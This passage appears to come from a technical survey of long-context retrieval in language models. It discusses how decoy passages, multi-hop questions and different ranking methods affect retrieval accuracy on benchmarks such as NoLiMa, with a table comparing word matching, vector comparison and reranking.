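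Part of the gap for Mistral-7B comes from decoys in the recent text that fills the system's spare slots. At 32,000 tokens, this text contained a decoy in 73 of 81 cases, and keeping the decoys out raised the score from 36 to 45. *UNREAL* shows that this kind of interference also occurs outside Oskin's system. With the right passage always present, wrong passages returned by a search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more were added. A search tends to return the wrong passages that most resemble the right one.

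### Where retrieval fails

Questions that need several passages are difficult because missing one passage can make the answer wrong. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each passage, it finds all the passages for a four-passage question only 41% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 609 news articles with questions that required two to four facts. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%.

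GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly with those ten passages, and 86% when it received every article that contained a needed fact and 20 irrelevant ones. The second condition guaranteed that the evidence was present, so the difference measures the accuracy lost to searching, not an inherent advantage of long windows. A fairer test gave both methods the same 11 research papers. On answerable questions, reading all the papers beat the best form of retrieval for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though with only 38 questions.

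Having many relevant passages also causes trouble when no search is involved. *Beyond Reward Engineering* reports that retrieval gets much worse when the relevant information is plentiful and scattered. Its training tasks target this problem. In one, conversations on different topics are shuffled together, and the model has to return, say, the fourth conversation about a given topic, which requires finding the three before it.

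Questions that chain two facts fail for another reason. The question matches the first passage, and only that passage contains the word that leads to the second. Oskin built a chain in which both passages were far away and the question shared no rare word with the answer. Mistral-7B never found the answer, even when it had processed the whole document with full attention beforehand. It seems that the first passage's cached states didn't contain the content of the second, so the model has to make the connection while answering. When the chain was within the window, the model got 16 of 16 right, but it could have scored 12 just by copying a string in the right format.

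Banerjee and colleagues also measured how hard the NoLiMa passages are to find without shared words. They split a text of a million characters into 5,671 passages, ranked them by relevance to each question, and counted how many a search must return to include the evidence for every question:

| Ranking method | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 307 | 1,061 |
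| Comparing one vector for the question with one for each passage | 104 | 920 |
| The same, reordered by a trained relevance model | 1 | 149 |

Comparing vectors helped only a little with the two-hop questions, where the search still had to return about a sixth of the passages, which made up more than a fifth of the text. The relevance model needed far fewer passages because it evaluates each one in light of the question. kNN attention is more like comparing vectors, because the model computes the stored keys before the question arrives. A memory searched this way may therefore need either a second ranking step or a model that first works out which words to look for.
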